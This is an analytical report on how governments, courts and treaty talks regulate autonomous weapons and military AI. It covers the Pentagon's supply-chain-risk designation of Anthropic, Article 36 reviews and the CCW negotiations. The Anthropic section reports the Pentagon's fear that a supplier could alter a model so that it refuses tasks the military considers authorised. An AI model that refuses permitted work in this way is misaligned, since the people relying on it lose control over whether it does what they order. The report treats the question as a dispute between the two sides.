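Speed has a benefit here, because a base without defences may lose people to a drone during a long legal review. The usual target is an aircraft with nobody on board. The danger is that the weapon misidentifies something else as a drone, as Patriot misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile. A longer legal review might not have caught that fault. The memo's rule on safety reviews matters more for this danger. The armed services need not repeat a review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material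 change creates a new risk. The rule therefore depends on someone recognising that moving a weapon from an empty desert to the approach path of an airport is a material change.

The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. It does not apply to attack drones, so it could affect the drone on the road only if faster approval helped the other side shoot it down.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

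Suppliers can also limit how armies use their products. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In September it began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Pentagon's AI platforms, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed.

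Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not a company, must make operational decisions, and said the exceptions he wanted concerned "high-level usage areas".

The Pentagon argues that a company should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He said this made the product a supply chain risk, because much of the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons makers, who could not use it for their work. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. The uses he listed go well beyond the two prohibitions that Anthropic names, so the two sides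 disagree about both what the terms prohibited and who should set them.

On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI, a competitor, soon agreed to let the Pentagon put its products to "any lawful use". The military nevertheless used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed. Michael says it no longer uses them for "war activities".

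The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

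On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. It did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

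The judges also considered how much control a supplier keeps over its model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing because it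 has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a thin basis for that forecast. The designation was still in force in late November.

Each side has a serious point about control. A commander needs to know that her software will do what she orders, and a model that refuses a lawful task during a battle departs from her intent just as one that attacks the wrong truck does. But a restriction that the supplier discloses in advance gives the army time to choose another tool, which a hidden fault does not. If the Pentagon's statement in June was accurate and its AI does not select targets by itself, the ban on fully autonomous weapons may have blocked nothing the Pentagon was doing at the time. That part of the dispute would be about future uses and who decides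 on them.

Anthropic's refusal would have stopped the drone on the road only if the drone depended on Claude. Software that recognises trucks does not need a large language model. An army that wanted one could buy it from a company with fewer restrictions.

### Rules in other countries

Ukraine has the strictest rule of the countries compared here, at least on paper. It officially bans AI in the final stage of an attack, which would have stopped the drone from choosing the truck. But if the drone maker's account of the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar is true, and the ban already applied without exceptions, that test violated it. Because the rule depends on the army's own restraint, it is weakest when the army has strong reasons to make exceptions, such as under heavy jamming.

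Britain said in 2022 that weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable. Like the American "appropriate", the phrase does not settle whether a careful decision to launch is enough involvement. Britain may now be reconsidering. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item on the Pentagon's doctrine, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This is weak evidence that Britain plans to do so, and it does not indicate any decision. Such a policy could allow the drone on the road unless the policy also required a working link.

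China, Russia and Israel invest heavily in autonomous weapons and had resisted calls for a new treaty up to 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which campaigns for one. The clinic says the same of the United States and Britain, so its claims are little help in showing how these governments' own rules differ.

In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, China described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The drone on the road may have the first three features, but if its software stays fixed after launch, it lacks the fifth, so a ban on weapons with all five would not cover it.

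If Ukrainian analysts are right about the V2U drones they recovered, Russia's internal rules, whatever they require, have not kept drones of this kind out of combat.

In response to reports about Lavender, the Israeli military said that analysts must independently verify each target. This requirement evidently does not cover every weapon Israel makes, because the Harpy attacks radars without such a check. If it did, it would stop the drone on the road, because no analyst sees the truck.

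## International law and the treaty talks

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons because a government can waive or rewrite its own directives but cannot waive a treaty it has joined. No such treaty exists yet. Older treaties on the conduct of war apply to every weapon, but governments disagree about whether those are enough.

### What the law already requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a drone that hunts for trucks would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They need test results to answer the last question, because a technical drawing cannot show how often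 the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier.

The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. States that have joined need not publish their review findings or let anyone check them. Article 36 also does not settle how much a software update has to change before a weapon counts as new. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the answer determines whether lawyers ever examine the version that is used. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States and France both listed the review of modified systems as unresolved, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

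The protocol also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The second duty is hard to apply to a drone with no radio link, because its commander could not see a school bus turn onto the road or stop the attack. She might argue that she did not breach the duty because nothing became apparent to her. A prosecutor could answer that she chose a weapon that made the duty impossible to perform. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drone may search for twenty minutes.

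Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes her forces commit if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A court could use it to convict a general who learns that his crews keep launching faulty drones into city streets and lets them continue, provided the launches were crimes. The doctrine does not cover a careful commander whose drone misidentifies a bus, and the intent requirement that Castellanos-Jankiewicz described is an obstacle to prosecuting her directly. Her state still owes compensation for violations by its armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty.

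### Whether those duties are enough

The United States argues that existing international law is sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that American delegates repeat: that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards of control would handicap armies against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

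"Meaningful human control" began as a campaigners' phrase and became a demand for a treaty requiring people to keep real understanding of and influence over each use of force. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard that used either that phrase or the wording then under negotiation, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute article reports that American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Their proposal would require less, because an officer can act carefully and in good faith without being able to stop the weapon.

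The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), relied on limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. It also asked states to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it would disable itself. It did not demand the "constant manual mode" that the article warns could result from a rigid requirement. The American directive also limits time and area. The two sides disagree less about what a commander should do than about whether a treaty should require it.

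Positions are furthest apart on bans. The ICRC accepts that existing law applies, but it would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups would acquire them.

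One proposed restriction would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These are much less likely than buses carrying soldiers to stop being lawful targets between launch and strike.

These rules would still allow Israel's Harpy to attack radars within limits. They would ban the ten quadcopters that, according to their maker, killed whatever they saw near Chasiv Yar, and they would stop a Molniya from hunting for propane tanks. They would also stop the drone on the road from picking out an ordinary truck full of shells, which is a lawful target because of its use. An army that depends on such drones to cut supply lines behind heavy jamming would have to find another way, so governments that expect to fight that kind of war have a serious reason to object.

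### How consensus shaped the wording

Governments have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 a CCW expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The principles are not legally binding and do not define how much human control is enough. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

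The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one, even on procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting unless the meeting restricted observers.

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before, shows why the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he thought that "should" might weaken duties states already had.

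Delegates at the preparatory meeting described other changes:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report of September 2026, as delegates described it |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised "directly or indirectly" (Italy) |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Removed (Brazil, Cuba) |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed (Cuba, Panama) |
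| Weapon altering its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Among the points that were missing and needed more work (France) |

The change in the first row from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" means that the control no longer has to be human and could come from a timer or a boundary in the software. The American delegation had refused "human control" in March and praised the new wording in September, so the change was probably one of the concessions made to win its agreement.

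Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had moved the most disputed paragraphs into informal sessions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who asked for what. Türkiye did put its reservations on record. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, that each "must" bound a state only to the extent of its existing duties, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

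Geith (2026) found in *Lowest Common Denominator* that several great powers in these talks consistently oppose new rules, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. He found that together these patterns hinder the mutual concessions that consensus usually encourages. The September report is a partial exception because the United States accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and a paragraph on control, but supporters of strict rules gave up more.

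### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that calls for negotiations but does not oblige any state to negotiate. According to an ICRC count quoted by A News, 163 states backed it. The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states must be outside it.

Support within the CCW was narrower. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. When the CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

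Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Under the compromise, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. China and India had asked in September for a mandate that everyone could accept, and India also wanted enough time to deliberate further.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and, according to A News, complained that the conference had excluded observers from many discussions. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published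 before the conference, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. A treaty is still possible, but any state that opposed one in November can block it again in 2028 under the same rule.

Supporters could turn to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The 1997 mine ban offers evidence for both sides. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, and most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia.

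### Pledges on military AI

Governments have also made commitments that cover more systems but are not legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls for testing, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

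A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. The ICRC took this as a sign of "the appetite for political action". Support had weakened by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the principles on human responsibility, chains of command and testing. China and the United States declined to sign, although the United States had supported the documents from the first two summits.

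### Decision-support and supply systems

The CCW experts' report concerns weapons that select and attack targets, so it does not cover software that only ranks targets for an officer. Article 36 might cover such software, because it applies to any new "means or method of warfare" as well as to weapons. A program that determines which thousand buildings planners see first arguably changes the method, but the protocol does not define the term, so a state could decide that no review is necessary. The duty to verify each target applies whatever software the officer used.

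Supply software is even further from the scope of the CCW talks, and only the general pledges on military AI clearly cover it. However, the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which every state has joined, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A depot program that sends blood first to the hospital serving the more important brigade arguably breaks this rule. A government lawyer could reply that the rule covers doctors treating patients, not supply deliveries. An army should settle that question before its engineers set the program's priorities.

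### How anyone could check

The December 2025 draft asked states to investigate incidents themselves and did not provide for inspectors. Inspectors would struggle anyway, because a drone that needs human approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The United States and India favour voluntary exchanges about how states apply the rules. These exchanges could spread good procedures, but a state is unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own violations.

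The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be easier to check than a duty of human control. Investigators who recovered a drone with readable memory could look for people on its target list, much as Ukrainian officials say they found propane tanks on the Molniya's list. Evidence of human control is mostly in mission files and review logs, which belong to the army under suspicion. The removal of traceability from the experts' report is therefore serious, because a duty to keep these records would have given a court records to demand.

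### Control that exists only on paper

An army could claim to satisfy a rule on human control by having an officer approve each target in 20 seconds. It might also argue that the rule does not apply, because the experts' description concerns weapons that attack without an operator's intervention, and the officer's approval is an intervention. But the description depends on what a system can do, so this argument fails for a drone that can attack without approval, even when an officer approves its targets.

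The older duty to verify works better against nominal supervision, because compliance depends on what the officer did to check the target. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has hardly done everything feasible, unless there was no time for more. But the word "feasible" weakens the duty, because an army that proposes a thousand targets a day can plead that it had too few reviewers, even though it chose the number of targets itself.

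A treaty could remove that excuse by tying the number of planned strikes to the number of people available to check them and requiring armies to log review times and refusals, with an exception for emergencies such as a missile attack. The December draft contained a request that states reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but it set no minimum for the time, information or authority an officer must have.
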